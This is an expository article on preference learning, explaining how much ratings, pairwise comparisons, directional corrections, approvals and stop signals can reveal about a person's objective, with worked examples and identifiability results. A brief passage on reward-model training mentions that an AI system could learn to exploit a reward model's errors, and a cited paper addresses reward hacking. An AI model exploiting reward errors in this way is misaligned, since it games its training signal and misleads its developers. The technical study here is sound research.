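# How much coarse, ordinal or direction-only feedback can reveal about an objective

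## What it means to pin down an objective, and the kinds of feedback

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what a person wants from their judgements. What they want is represented by an objective, a function that gives each outcome a value according to how good it is for that person. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, usually call it a reward function, and engineers who prefer lower numbers to be better call it a cost function. Few people can write their objective down, and many cannot put a reliable number on even one outcome, but they can often answer coarser questions, such as which of two things is better or which way to change something.

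Long reports can be easier to compare than to score. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write up what they find, describes two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how far the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older consumers into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. A reader may not know whether the first report deserves 71 or 78 out of 100, but can still easily say which of the two is more useful. To collect human judgements, Wu and colleagues showed people 80 pairs of reports and let them choose A, B or a tie. They also point out that the better report of a pair may still fail to meet the essential requirements of the task.

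*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people are more consistent when they compare. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings by giving marks from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, the experts reached 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with marks. They made far more comparisons (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Comparisons put the paintings in order without showing where "good" begins, so Zhao and colleagues needed the marks on which experts agreed to tie that order to the 1–5 scale.

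### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What the person gives | For the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar rating | A number for how good one outcome is | "66 out of 100" |
| Comparison | Which of two outcomes is better, but not by how much | "The first draft is better" |
| Directional correction | Which way to change an outcome, but not how far | "Make it shorter" |
| Approval | Yes or no to whether one outcome is acceptable | "Yes, send it" |
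| Stop signal | An intervention that ends a behaviour in progress, with no replacement | The reader halts an AI system on page ten of its draft |

The directional correction is the least familiar of these. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) studied it in robots in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, where a person might say "go left" without saying how far. The correction only has to point towards some improvement, not necessarily the steepest one, so half of all possible corrections qualify at any moment. A correction with a definite size is harder to get right, because the closer the robot comes to the desired motion, the easier it is to push it too far. Similarly, an editor's "shorter" can be sound advice about a draft that is two paragraphs too long, while cutting five pages would make it worse.

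A stop signal gives some information about an objective, even though the person proposes no alternative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets the signal by considering what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the choice implies that they prefer the robot staying still from then on to it finishing its planned motion. The paper treats praise and punishment similarly, as judgements against what the person expected to see. However, nobody observes the options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess about them leads to a wrong inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and carry too little information to use alone.

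### An objective with three weights

Researchers often model the objective as a weighted sum of features. Wu and colleagues compute each report's total score this way, using weights they set themselves: 30 for responsiveness to the question, 30 for evidence, 20 for insight and 20 for readability. In preference learning, the weights are unknown, and researchers infer them from a person's answers.

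Suppose that the reader of the report cares about accuracy, brevity and tone, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The value of a draft is

V = a × accuracy + b × brevity + t × tone,

where the weights a, b and t each lie somewhere between 0 and 1. The reader's true weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, though the reader could not state them. The first draft has 8 for accuracy, 3 for brevity and 6 for tone, which makes its value 6.6. The second has 6, 7 and 5, which makes 6.0. The reader says that the first is better. Someone who knows the features but not the weights can now write

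8a + 3b + 6t > 6a + 7b + 5t, which simplifies to 2a + t > 4b.

So one comparison yields one linear inequality on the weights. The possible weights fill a cube, and the inequality divides it along a plane. Every point on the wrong side of the plane contradicts the answer, and removing those points is called a cut. The remaining points form the candidate set, the set of all objectives still consistent with the answers so far. Here the cut leaves 37.5% of the cube. If the reader had preferred the second draft, 62.5% would have remained.

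A directional correction rules out candidates in the same way. Suppose that trimming the first draft loses one point of accuracy for every four points of brevity it gains. If the reader says "shorter", then 4b > a, and the two answers together leave a quarter of the cube. Asking the reader to compare two drafts rules out nothing if one is better on accuracy, brevity and tone, because every candidate ranks that draft higher.

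An approval means that V is above a threshold the reader has not stated, so it adds another unknown. A scalar rating reveals much more, if it is accurate. A mark of 66 out of 100 would mean that V is exactly 6.6, and three such marks, on drafts with sufficiently different features, would be enough to calculate all three weights. But the reader's marks would have to follow the objective exactly, on a known scale, and the disagreement among the painting experts is a reason to doubt that they would.

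All of this also assumes the list of features is right. If the reader cares about charts, which aren't on the list, no choice of a, b and t will fit the answers for long.

### Three different goals

"Learning what someone wants" can mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of feedback. The most demanding is learning the whole objective, including every weight. Learning enough to rank the available options requires less, and finding only the best option requires less still. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), a survey of methods that learn by repeatedly comparing options, treats finding the best option, finding the top few and ranking them all as separate problems.

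The three-weight example shows how much the goals can differ. One comparison is enough for a reader who only has to choose between the two drafts, but the quarter of the cube that remains after the correction still includes the weights of very different people. Someone with weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 and someone with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 agree about these two drafts. They would soon disagree about a third, because the first cares mostly about accuracy and the second mostly about tone.

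Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that a common way of choosing questions ignores this difference. It picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights, so it gives as much priority to a weight that affects a few options as to one that affects nearly all of them. They propose treating objectives that lead to the same behaviour as equivalent. That is sensible when the designer knows what the objective will be used for, but there is reason to learn more if the options may change. For example, people may answer questions about a simulated robot and then live with a real one. A ranking of the simulated motions is of little help then unless it came with weights that also apply to the real robot.

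### What answers could settle, and how many it takes

A feature of the objective is identifiable from a kind of feedback if unlimited answers of that kind would settle it. For example, no number of comparisons between two drafts will establish whether either is good enough to send, so that feature is not identifiable from comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several objectives often fit even infinite data equally well, and that this does no harm when all of them lead to the same result in use. Query complexity is the number of answers a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. It can be high even for an identifiable feature. If a reader wavers between two nearly equal drafts, it may take a great many repeated questions to find out which one they prefer on the whole.

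For query complexity there is a simple lower limit, which comes from counting. With a single unknown number the best strategy is binary search: ask whether the number lies above the midpoint, keep the correct half and repeat. With r weights, the candidate set starts as a box. Any yes-or-no question divides it into two parts, and at least one part holds half the volume or more. An unlucky run of n answers therefore leaves at least 1/2ⁿ of the original box. To finish, the learner must confine each weight to an interval of the desired precision, and that small box is only (precision/range)ʳ of the original. It follows that

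n ≥ r × log₂(range/precision).

Confining each of the three weights to a hundredth of its range divides the space into 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 boxes. Since log₂ of a million is 19.9, the learner needs at least 20 answers. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) proved a general version of this result. If it takes N regions of the permitted size to cover all the candidates, then a learner who may ask any yes-or-no question needs log₂ N questions, rounded up, and that many are enough. A learner who has to be right only half the time needs about one question fewer, apart from a doubling of the permitted error.

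Real feedback rarely does as well, because a person can answer only some kinds of question. The reader can say which draft is better, but not whether the true weights lie in the first half-million boxes. Doubling all three weights also leaves every comparison unchanged, so a learner who relies on comparisons has to fix one weight by convention and look for the other two relative to it, for which the bound is 14. Volume can also be a misleading measure of how much uncertainty remains. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) gives the example of a long thin rectangle. Cutting it lengthwise removes half its area but leaves its length, where most of the uncertainty lies, unchanged, so a good method has to take into account the shape of the candidate set as well as its size.

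By the formula, adding weights requires far more answers than adding precision. Ten times the precision on all three weights takes only ten more answers. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists language models that represent a text by 4,096 features, and confining each of 4,096 weights to a hundredth of its range would take more than 27,000 answers. Collecting them may be slow. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required annotators to read both reports in each pair in full and allowed them at most 30 pairs a day. At that rate, one person would need about 900 days to give 27,000 answers.

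Less ambitious goals need less feedback. Suppose someone has nine reports on one question, as Wu and colleagues did for each of their tasks. The reports can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them all takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case. Finding the best takes eight, since each of the other reports has to lose at least one comparison. Both figures assume that the answers are never wrong.

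### When answers are uncertain

People contradict themselves, especially when two outcomes are close. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one outcome to another equal the difference in their value:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)).

The two drafts differ by 0.6, so the reader would choose the first about 65% of the time. With a difference of 3, it would be about 95%. Under this model, a comparison makes the candidates that disagree with the answer less probable instead of removing them. Removing them, as in the previous sections, is the limiting case of a person who never errs. Only differences in value enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), which used the model to turn votes on research reports into scores for three AI systems, gave its baseline system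 a score of 1,000 and measured the others relative to it. The model makes the strong assumption that the chance of an error depends only on the gap in value, but Kaufmann and colleagues report that human judgements also lean towards whatever is easy to judge, such as an assertive tone over factual accuracy.

Developers use the same formula to train a reward model, which predicts people's judgements and stands in for them when developers train an AI system. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method. Developers collect many pairs of responses and record which one a person preferred. They take an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. If they adjust only the last layer, this is the three-weight problem again, with thousands of features that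 the language model has already learned in place of accuracy, brevity and tone. Finally, developers train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They penalise the system for straying far from its starting point, because the reward model has errors that the system could otherwise learn to exploit.

One pair of answers in Liu and colleagues' survey shows how little a single preference record contains. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the record does not show which of those differences mattered.

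## What unlimited answers of each kind can reveal

Answers shrink the set of candidate objectives until all those that remain predict the same answers, after which more answers of the same kind don't help. Skalse and colleagues work out where this limit lies for several kinds of feedback, and whether the set is then narrow enough for a given purpose.

Two objectives belong to the same feedback group if people who held them would give the same answers, or the same answers with the same probabilities if people make mistakes. Unlimited answers reveal which feedback group contains the true objective, but not which member it is. Two objectives belong to the same use group if using them leads to the same result, such as the same choice of draft. The feedback is sufficient for the use if every feedback group fits inside a single use group. In symbols, if f(R) stands for the answers that an objective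 R produces and g(R) for the result, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Three drafts can be ranked in six ways if there are no ties. A complete ranking therefore sorts objectives into six feedback groups, while the choice of the best draft sorts them into three use groups. Everyone who ranks the drafts in the same order also picks the same best draft, so a ranking is sufficient for choosing. Someone's favourite doesn't determine their full ranking, since people with the same favourite may disagree about the other two.

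Sometimes neither of two kinds of feedback can replace the other. For example, approvals can show that two drafts are both good enough to send, which comparisons cannot, but comparisons are needed to show which of the two is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such kinds always leaves less ambiguity about the objective than either does alone.

Their theorems concern tasks with several steps. At each step an AI system is in some state, takes an action and moves to another state, possibly with some randomness. The reward function gives each step a number. A complete run from the start is a trajectory, and any stretch of it is a fragment. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step before it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected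 return.

### Changes that answers can miss

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, for example by doubling all the reader's weights. It doesn't change the order of the drafts or which policies are optimal.

A monotonic transformation keeps the order of the rewards but may change the gaps between them. Squaring the values of the reader's two drafts turns 6.6 and 6.0 into 43.56 and 36, so the first draft is still better. But squaring can change the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the reader can keep a draft worth 6 or commission a rewrite that is equally likely to be worth 9 or 2. The rewrite is worth 5.5 on average, so the reader should keep the draft. After squaring, the draft is worth 36 and the rewrite 42.5 on average, so the reader should commission the rewrite. Skalse and colleagues consider monotonic transformations that keep zero at zero,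 because comparing a step with doing nothing would reveal any other kind.

Potential shaping moves reward between the steps of a run. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a run goes from a blank page to an outline to a finished report. Writing the outline earns 0 and finishing earns 6, so the return is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Now let Φ be 10 for the outline and 0 for the other two states. Writing the outline then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and finishing earns 6 − 10 = −4, so the return is still 9 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4. Comparisons between complete runs therefore can't reveal the change, but comparisons between fragments can, because the return for the outline alone rises from 0 to 9. If Φ has the same value k in every starting state, the return of every complete run falls by k, so comparisons between complete runs still give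 the same results.

Finally, answers about things that can happen reveal nothing about the reward for a step that never can.

### Error-free and noisy comparisons

To allow for mistakes, Skalse and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with an extra factor β for how reliable the person is. The log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another are β times the difference in return. Researchers often call this Boltzmann noise. With unlimited answers and a known β, it leads to two exact results:

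- Comparisons between fragments of any length reveal the reward for every possible step.
- Comparisons between complete trajectories reveal the rewards up to potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state. They also leave open the reward for any step that no trajectory can reach.

The proof for fragments uses a comparison between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person prefers the step with probability p, the step's reward must be (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

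Error-free comparisons reveal less. Comparisons of fragments always leave the scale open. Apart from the rewards for impossible steps, they never leave more open than a monotonic transformation that keeps zero at zero. How much they leave open between these limits depends on the task. If there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ, taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once. A person who reports that tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only the scale open. At the other extreme, if a single rewarding step leads to a state where nothing more ever happens, any positive reward for that step fits the answers. Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories leave open at least the scale, potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and the rewards for unreachable steps. In some tasks they leave more open, and nobody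 has yet described the full set.

Noisy comparisons of either sort are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that the answers were about, and so are exact ratings of complete trajectories. Error-free comparisons are not always enough, because a monotonic transformation can reverse a decision about an uncertain outcome, as it did for the rewrite. Error-free comparisons between complete trajectories are enough when every action has a certain outcome, since choosing how to act then amounts to choosing a trajectory. When outcomes are uncertain, a person can supply the missing information by comparing gambles, such as an even chance of two trajectories against a third for certain. Error-free comparisons of gambles leave open only the scale, potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and the unreachable steps, none of which affects the optimal policy.

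Someone who makes mistakes reveals more than someone who never does, because mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows, so their frequency measures the gap. This requires a great many answers and noise that has exactly the assumed form. With β = 1, a person wrongly prefers a reward of 0 to a reward of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a reward of 11 about once in 60,000. It also requires knowing β, since *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone also cannot separate what people value from what they pay attention to.

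### Ratios of weights but not their scale

The running example has only one step, and squaring a weighted sum produces something that is no longer a weighted sum. Error-free comparisons therefore leave only the scale undetermined, provided the drafts are varied enough.

We can find the ratio of a to b by offering the reader pairs of drafts with the same tone, where the second scores one point lower on accuracy but higher on brevity. If the reader's weights are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, they refuse the exchange for two extra points of brevity, accept it for four and are indifferent at three. The number of extra points that leaves a reader indifferent always equals a/b, so here a/b = 3. Exchanging accuracy for tone gives a/t = 3 in the same way. The weights must then be 0.6s, 0.2s and 0.2s for some positive s, which no comparison can reveal.

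A fixed menu may not include the exchange that is needed. Suppose there are only three drafts, all with 6 for tone:

| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |

The reader prefers A to B, so 4b > a, and B to C, so 3a > 8b. The ratio a/b must therefore be between 2.67 and 4. Comparing A with C only shows that the ratio is above 2, which the first two comparisons already imply, and repeating the questions adds nothing. The weight on tone could be anything, because the options don't differ in tone. Liu and colleagues make the general point that comparisons can only identify combinations of weights that affect the differences between options.

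This makes no difference when choosing among A, B and C, because every remaining candidate ranks them the same way. It would matter if someone wrote a fourth draft that scored 7 for accuracy and 9.5 for brevity, with the same tone. That draft would be better than A if a/b is below 3.5 and worse if a/b is above 3.5, and both are still possible.

### When people judge more than the sum of rewards

The results so far assume that people judge a fragment by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this assumption describes people's choices poorly. They also prove that, even if it were accurate, comparisons between equal-length fragments could fail to identify an optimal policy in three situations.

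When people make no errors, their rankings of outcomes can fail to reveal which action is better. In Knox and colleagues' example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The risky action is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the risky action would be worth −0.5 on average, and the safe action would be better. In both cases, the person would rank winning first, safety second and losing last.

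They show that the same problem can arise without randomness. Suppose an AI system can leave a maze directly, with a penalty of 10, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4, but the direct exit is better if each has a penalty of 6. A person who compares single steps will dislike the direct exit most in both cases.

Another failure occurs in tasks that can end sooner or later, even with noisy answers. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and rewards are not discounted. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change comparisons between fragments of equal length, since both gain the same amount. But the robot now earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy fragments, which relies on comparing fragments of different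 lengths. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on grids, learning from summed rewards performed extremely badly in such tasks unless they added a workaround. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every run the same length.

Finally, comparisons between single steps reveal nothing about the discount factor, which Skalse and colleagues take as known. Suppose an AI system can earn 5 now or 8 three steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 5.8 now, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only 4.1, so taking the 5 is better. Developers usually train language models on comparisons between single responses. If each conversation ends after that response, there is no later reward to discount, so not knowing the discount factor matters more for systems that work over many steps.

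Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions by their regret. The regret of an action is the best expected return available before it minus the best expected return still available after choosing it. They compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its summed reward is higher. The second was driven well in a bad situation, so its regret is lower, and most people would probably prefer how it was driven.

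Under this model, comparisons always identify the optimal policies, with or without errors and even if the discount factor is unknown. Fragments containing only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the fragments at the top of the person's ranking are exactly the optimal ones. Together, these fragments show which actions are optimal in each state.

Knox and colleagues also tested the model on people recruited online, who compared routes in a delivery game. The vehicle earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained or lost small amounts on the way. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the policies learned with it tended to be better. However, the participants had been trained, and the game was simple and had no randomness. The researchers acknowledge that people who know less may be unable to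 recognise a good decision.

The two papers together also imply that regret cannot show how the reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, because it depends only on the action's average result. In the gamble above, a reward of 0.5 for both winning and losing would produce the same regrets as 11 and −10. If the chance of winning then fell to 30%, the gamble would really be worth −3.7, but a system that had learned 0.5 for both outcomes would go on taking it. Skalse and colleagues prove that feedback with this limitation puts essentially no constraint on the expected reward for an action wherever its odds change. So although regret is a good basis for learning how to act in one environment, it is a bad one for learning an objective to use in another.

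### Mistaken beliefs and later proposals

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that learning from regret works only if the person understands the environment. For example, someone may want a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, so they prefer to see it go left. A learner that has the true layout, and assumes the person knows it, will infer that the person values being on the left.

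Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people add up the rewards in a fragment, plus their own estimate of what will follow. The learner infers both the rewards and the estimates from the choices, so the mistaken belief ends up in the estimates. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the inferred rewards are correct even if the beliefs are wrong. One of their assumptions is that the person expects the effects of the past to fade eventually, which may be a strong assumption when mistakes are irreversible.

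In one test, two simulated people had the same goal in a grid of 25 squares but different beliefs about whether its edges connected. The method recovered the same rewards from both, but it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range. Learning was faster when both fragments in a comparison ended on the same square, because the estimates of what would follow cancelled out.

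The method also works if people do judge by summed reward, since the estimates can all be zero. By contrast, a learner that assumes people judge by regret can fail if they don't. Suppose staying in a good state gives slightly less immediate reward than moving to a bad one, where every further step gives a reward of −1. Someone who looks only at immediate reward will prefer the move. The learner will interpret this preference as a judgement about regret and conclude that moving is optimal, so the AI system will leave the good state. Marklund and Van Roy's tests included no human choices, so it remains unclear which of these models describes people best. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another model, between summed reward and regret, that takes some account of the future without assuming that people know the optimal policy.

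Comparing complete trajectories can also avoid the dispute. Knox and colleagues point out that regret and summed reward make the same predictions for complete trajectories that start from the same point, if no chance is involved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories partly for this reason, although doing so makes it harder to tell which steps made one trajectory better.

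Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to answer according to a chosen preference model. Participants followed the model closely when they could see each fragment's regret or summed reward, or had practised judging by it. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, training in one of the models did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because learning the model and then applying it elsewhere was too tiring. So what a comparison reveals depends partly on how the researcher asks for it.

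### Several objectives at once

A person may be unable to choose between two drafts because one is more accurate and the other is shorter. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be compared. The paper treats the last answer, which earlier methods usually threw away, as a sign that the person has several conflicting objectives.

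The model extends Bradley–Terry. The chance of preferring the first option rises with the sum of its advantages over the second on each objective, counting disadvantages as negative. The chance of answering "cannot be compared" rises with how unequal those advantages are. For example, an option that is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 1 on another has the same sum, 2, as an option that is better by 1 on both, but its advantages are more unequal, so "cannot be compared" is a more likely answer.

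Drago and colleagues assume that the number of objectives is known, that each is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons are varied enough. The last condition requires at least k(k + 1)/2 different pairs for k features, which is 6 for three features and about 8.4 million for 4,096. Under these assumptions, they prove that unlimited answers reveal the sum of the objectives for every trajectory, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. With two objectives, the answers also reveal each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. The strength of the conflict remains unknown because stronger conflict has the same effect on the answers as a person who is more sensitive to it.

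With three or more objectives, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers. Suppose one draft is better than another by 3 on the first objective and equal on the other two. Replacing each objective with twice the average of all three, minus itself, changes these advantages to −1, 2 and 2. The sum is still 3 and the spread is the same, so the person would give each answer with the same probability as before. But the draft, which was originally worse on nothing, is now worse on the first objective and better on the other two.

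This is acceptable for some uses. The policy that maximises the sum of the objectives is always correct. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, Drago and colleagues guarantee that no other policy is better on every objective when the weights are close to equal, but only approximately otherwise. With more than three, they have no useful guarantee when the weights are far from equal. They suspect, but have not proved, that four possible answers can never separate more than a few objectives. Someone who needs to know about accuracy in particular would do better to ask about it directly.

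### What each kind of feedback leaves open

None of these theorems covers directional corrections, approvals or stop signals, but we can still test what each reveals by looking for a change to the objective that would leave every answer the same. A directional correction shows only whether value rises or falls nearby. If there are two good ways to write a report, with worse versions in between, corrections can lead to the best version of each without showing which of the two is better. This problem doesn't arise when the objective is a weighted sum, and corrections then reveal the ratios of the weights. Approvals with one fixed threshold don't reveal how outcomes on the same side of it rank against each other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that approvals at two thresholds, added to comparisons, can reveal the average and spread of a varying judgement.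 A stop signal shows only that stopping seemed better than carrying on.

The table assumes unlimited answers that follow the stated model. It leaves out steps that can never happen, whose rewards always remain unknown.

| Feedback | What it leaves open | Uses that can tolerate this |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scalar ratings of complete runs | How the reward is divided among the steps | Ranking runs, finding an optimal policy, checking a run against a known standard |
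| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | The scale, the zero point and the division among steps; often the size of the gaps too | Ranking runs, and finding an optimal policy if outcomes are certain |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, with β known | The zero point and the division among steps | Finding an optimal policy, even if outcomes are uncertain |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length, with β known | Nothing | Any use that involves the same possible steps |
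| Error-free comparisons of gambles over complete runs | The scale, the zero point and the division among steps | Finding an optimal policy, even if outcomes are uncertain |
| Comparisons based on regret | How the reward is divided among steps and among the possible outcomes of an action | Finding an optimal policy in the same environment |
| Four-answer comparisons with several objectives | With two, which is which and how strongly they conflict; with more, the objectives themselves | Maximising the sum of the objectives |
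| Directional corrections | The scale, the size of the gaps and which of two separate peaks is higher | Improving one outcome step by step; ranking outcomes if the objective is a weighted sum |
| Approvals with one threshold | The order of outcomes on the same side of the threshold | Deciding whether an outcome is acceptable |
| Stop signals | What the system should do instead | Deciding when to halt the same behaviour |

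## Recovering strength of preference when trade-offs depend on it

Even error-free comparisons often do not reveal how much better one option is than another, which matters when someone cannot have every improvement at once and must decide which to give up.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) study this problem for developers of language models. A developer collects comparisons between two responses to the same prompt (the question or instruction given to a model) and uses them to choose between models. Suppose model B gives slightly better responses than model A to two of three prompts, and the developer values each improvement at 0.2. The third prompt is a medical question on which A avoids a dangerous error, and the developer values avoiding it at 100. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

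They prove that no method using only comparisons of this kind can always choose the model that the developer prefers. Another developer could prefer the same response to each prompt but value the medical improvement at only 0.3, which would make B better by 0.1. Both developers give the same answers, however many comparisons they make, so any method must choose the same model for both and will be wrong for one of them.

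Ordinary training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end, the model fitted the 100 comparisons better on average but fitted 27% of them worse than at the start.

### What the theorem depends on

The theorem is about choosing from a limited set of models. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Developers rarely have such a model, partly because they usually keep the trained model close to its starting point.

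The theorem also assumes that nothing connects the prompts. In the three-weight example, comparisons show that a point of accuracy is worth three points of brevity. If the same weights apply to every prompt, this ratio also settles trade-offs between prompts. For example, two points of accuracy on one prompt (worth 1.2) outweigh three points of brevity on another (worth 0.6). The ratio no longer settles these trade-offs if accuracy matters far more for a medical question than for a recipe and no feature on the list captures the difference.

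Most importantly, nobody in the theorem compares improvements across prompts. The two developers above would answer differently if asked whether they would rather have the better medical answer or both of the other improvements. Comparing whole models also reveals this difference. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats a comparison between two policies as a separate kind of feedback. Each answer shows which policy has the higher expected return, so it narrows the candidate set just as a comparison between drafts does.

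The obstacle is that these comparisons can take a lot of work. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, they prefer. Bundles of two or three prompts are easier to compare, but each answer gives only an inequality. To learn that the medical improvement is worth 500 of the others, someone would have to vary the size of the bundle until the developer was indifferent.

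### Strength from how often people disagree

Developers usually infer strength from choice frequencies, using the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how many independent answers to the same question are needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1, assuming the model is exactly right and β = 1.

| Gap in value | How often people choose the better option | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
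| 0.2 | 55% | About 400 |
| 1 | 73% | About 500 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | About 100,000 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | About 1,000,000 |
| 100 | All but about 4 times in 10⁴⁴ | More than 10⁴⁵ |

Even distinguishing a frequency of 99.9% from one of 99.99% takes thousands of answers. In 5,000 answers, the average number of mistakes is five at 99.9% and 0.5 at 99.99%. A gap of 100, like the one in the medical example, is impossible to measure this way.

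Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that the frequency of a preference measures its importance at all. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equal because the frequencies are equal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe and a reward model has to infer strength from similar pairs.

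Another of their arguments against Bradley–Terry is weaker. They asked people how much various improvements were worth and found that the amounts did not follow the logistic distribution. But the model assumes that distribution only for people's errors in judging a given gap, so it is compatible with any mix of large and small gaps across pairs.

#### Differences that people miss

A near-even split may mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that they differ in a way few people notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* represents this by multiplying the size of each difference by the attention people pay to it. A subtle error in a fluent response can matter a lot and still produce a near-even split. The number of judgments needed to find out which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples it, and if people pay no attention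 to the difference, no number of judgments is enough.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C, but not A's advantages, so they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by overall win rate, so it ranks B (64%) first, ahead of A (60%).

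The paper looks for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two anonymous language models. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, must sum to zero. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke this rule. Random noise would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. But combining votes from different people and prompts can also break the rule, so these votes do not show that inattention was the cause.

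#### What an even split means

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that look identical in anonymous, forced choices. When the answers split evenly between two drafts, everyone may be wavering, or half the people may firmly prefer one draft and half the other. Or everyone may think the drafts are tied or impossible to compare, and pick at random because the form doesn't let them say so.

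If people waver, a developer can average their answers. If they firmly disagree, it may be better to give different people different drafts. If they are guessing, the developer should ask something else. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, but that two changes to the procedure make it possible.

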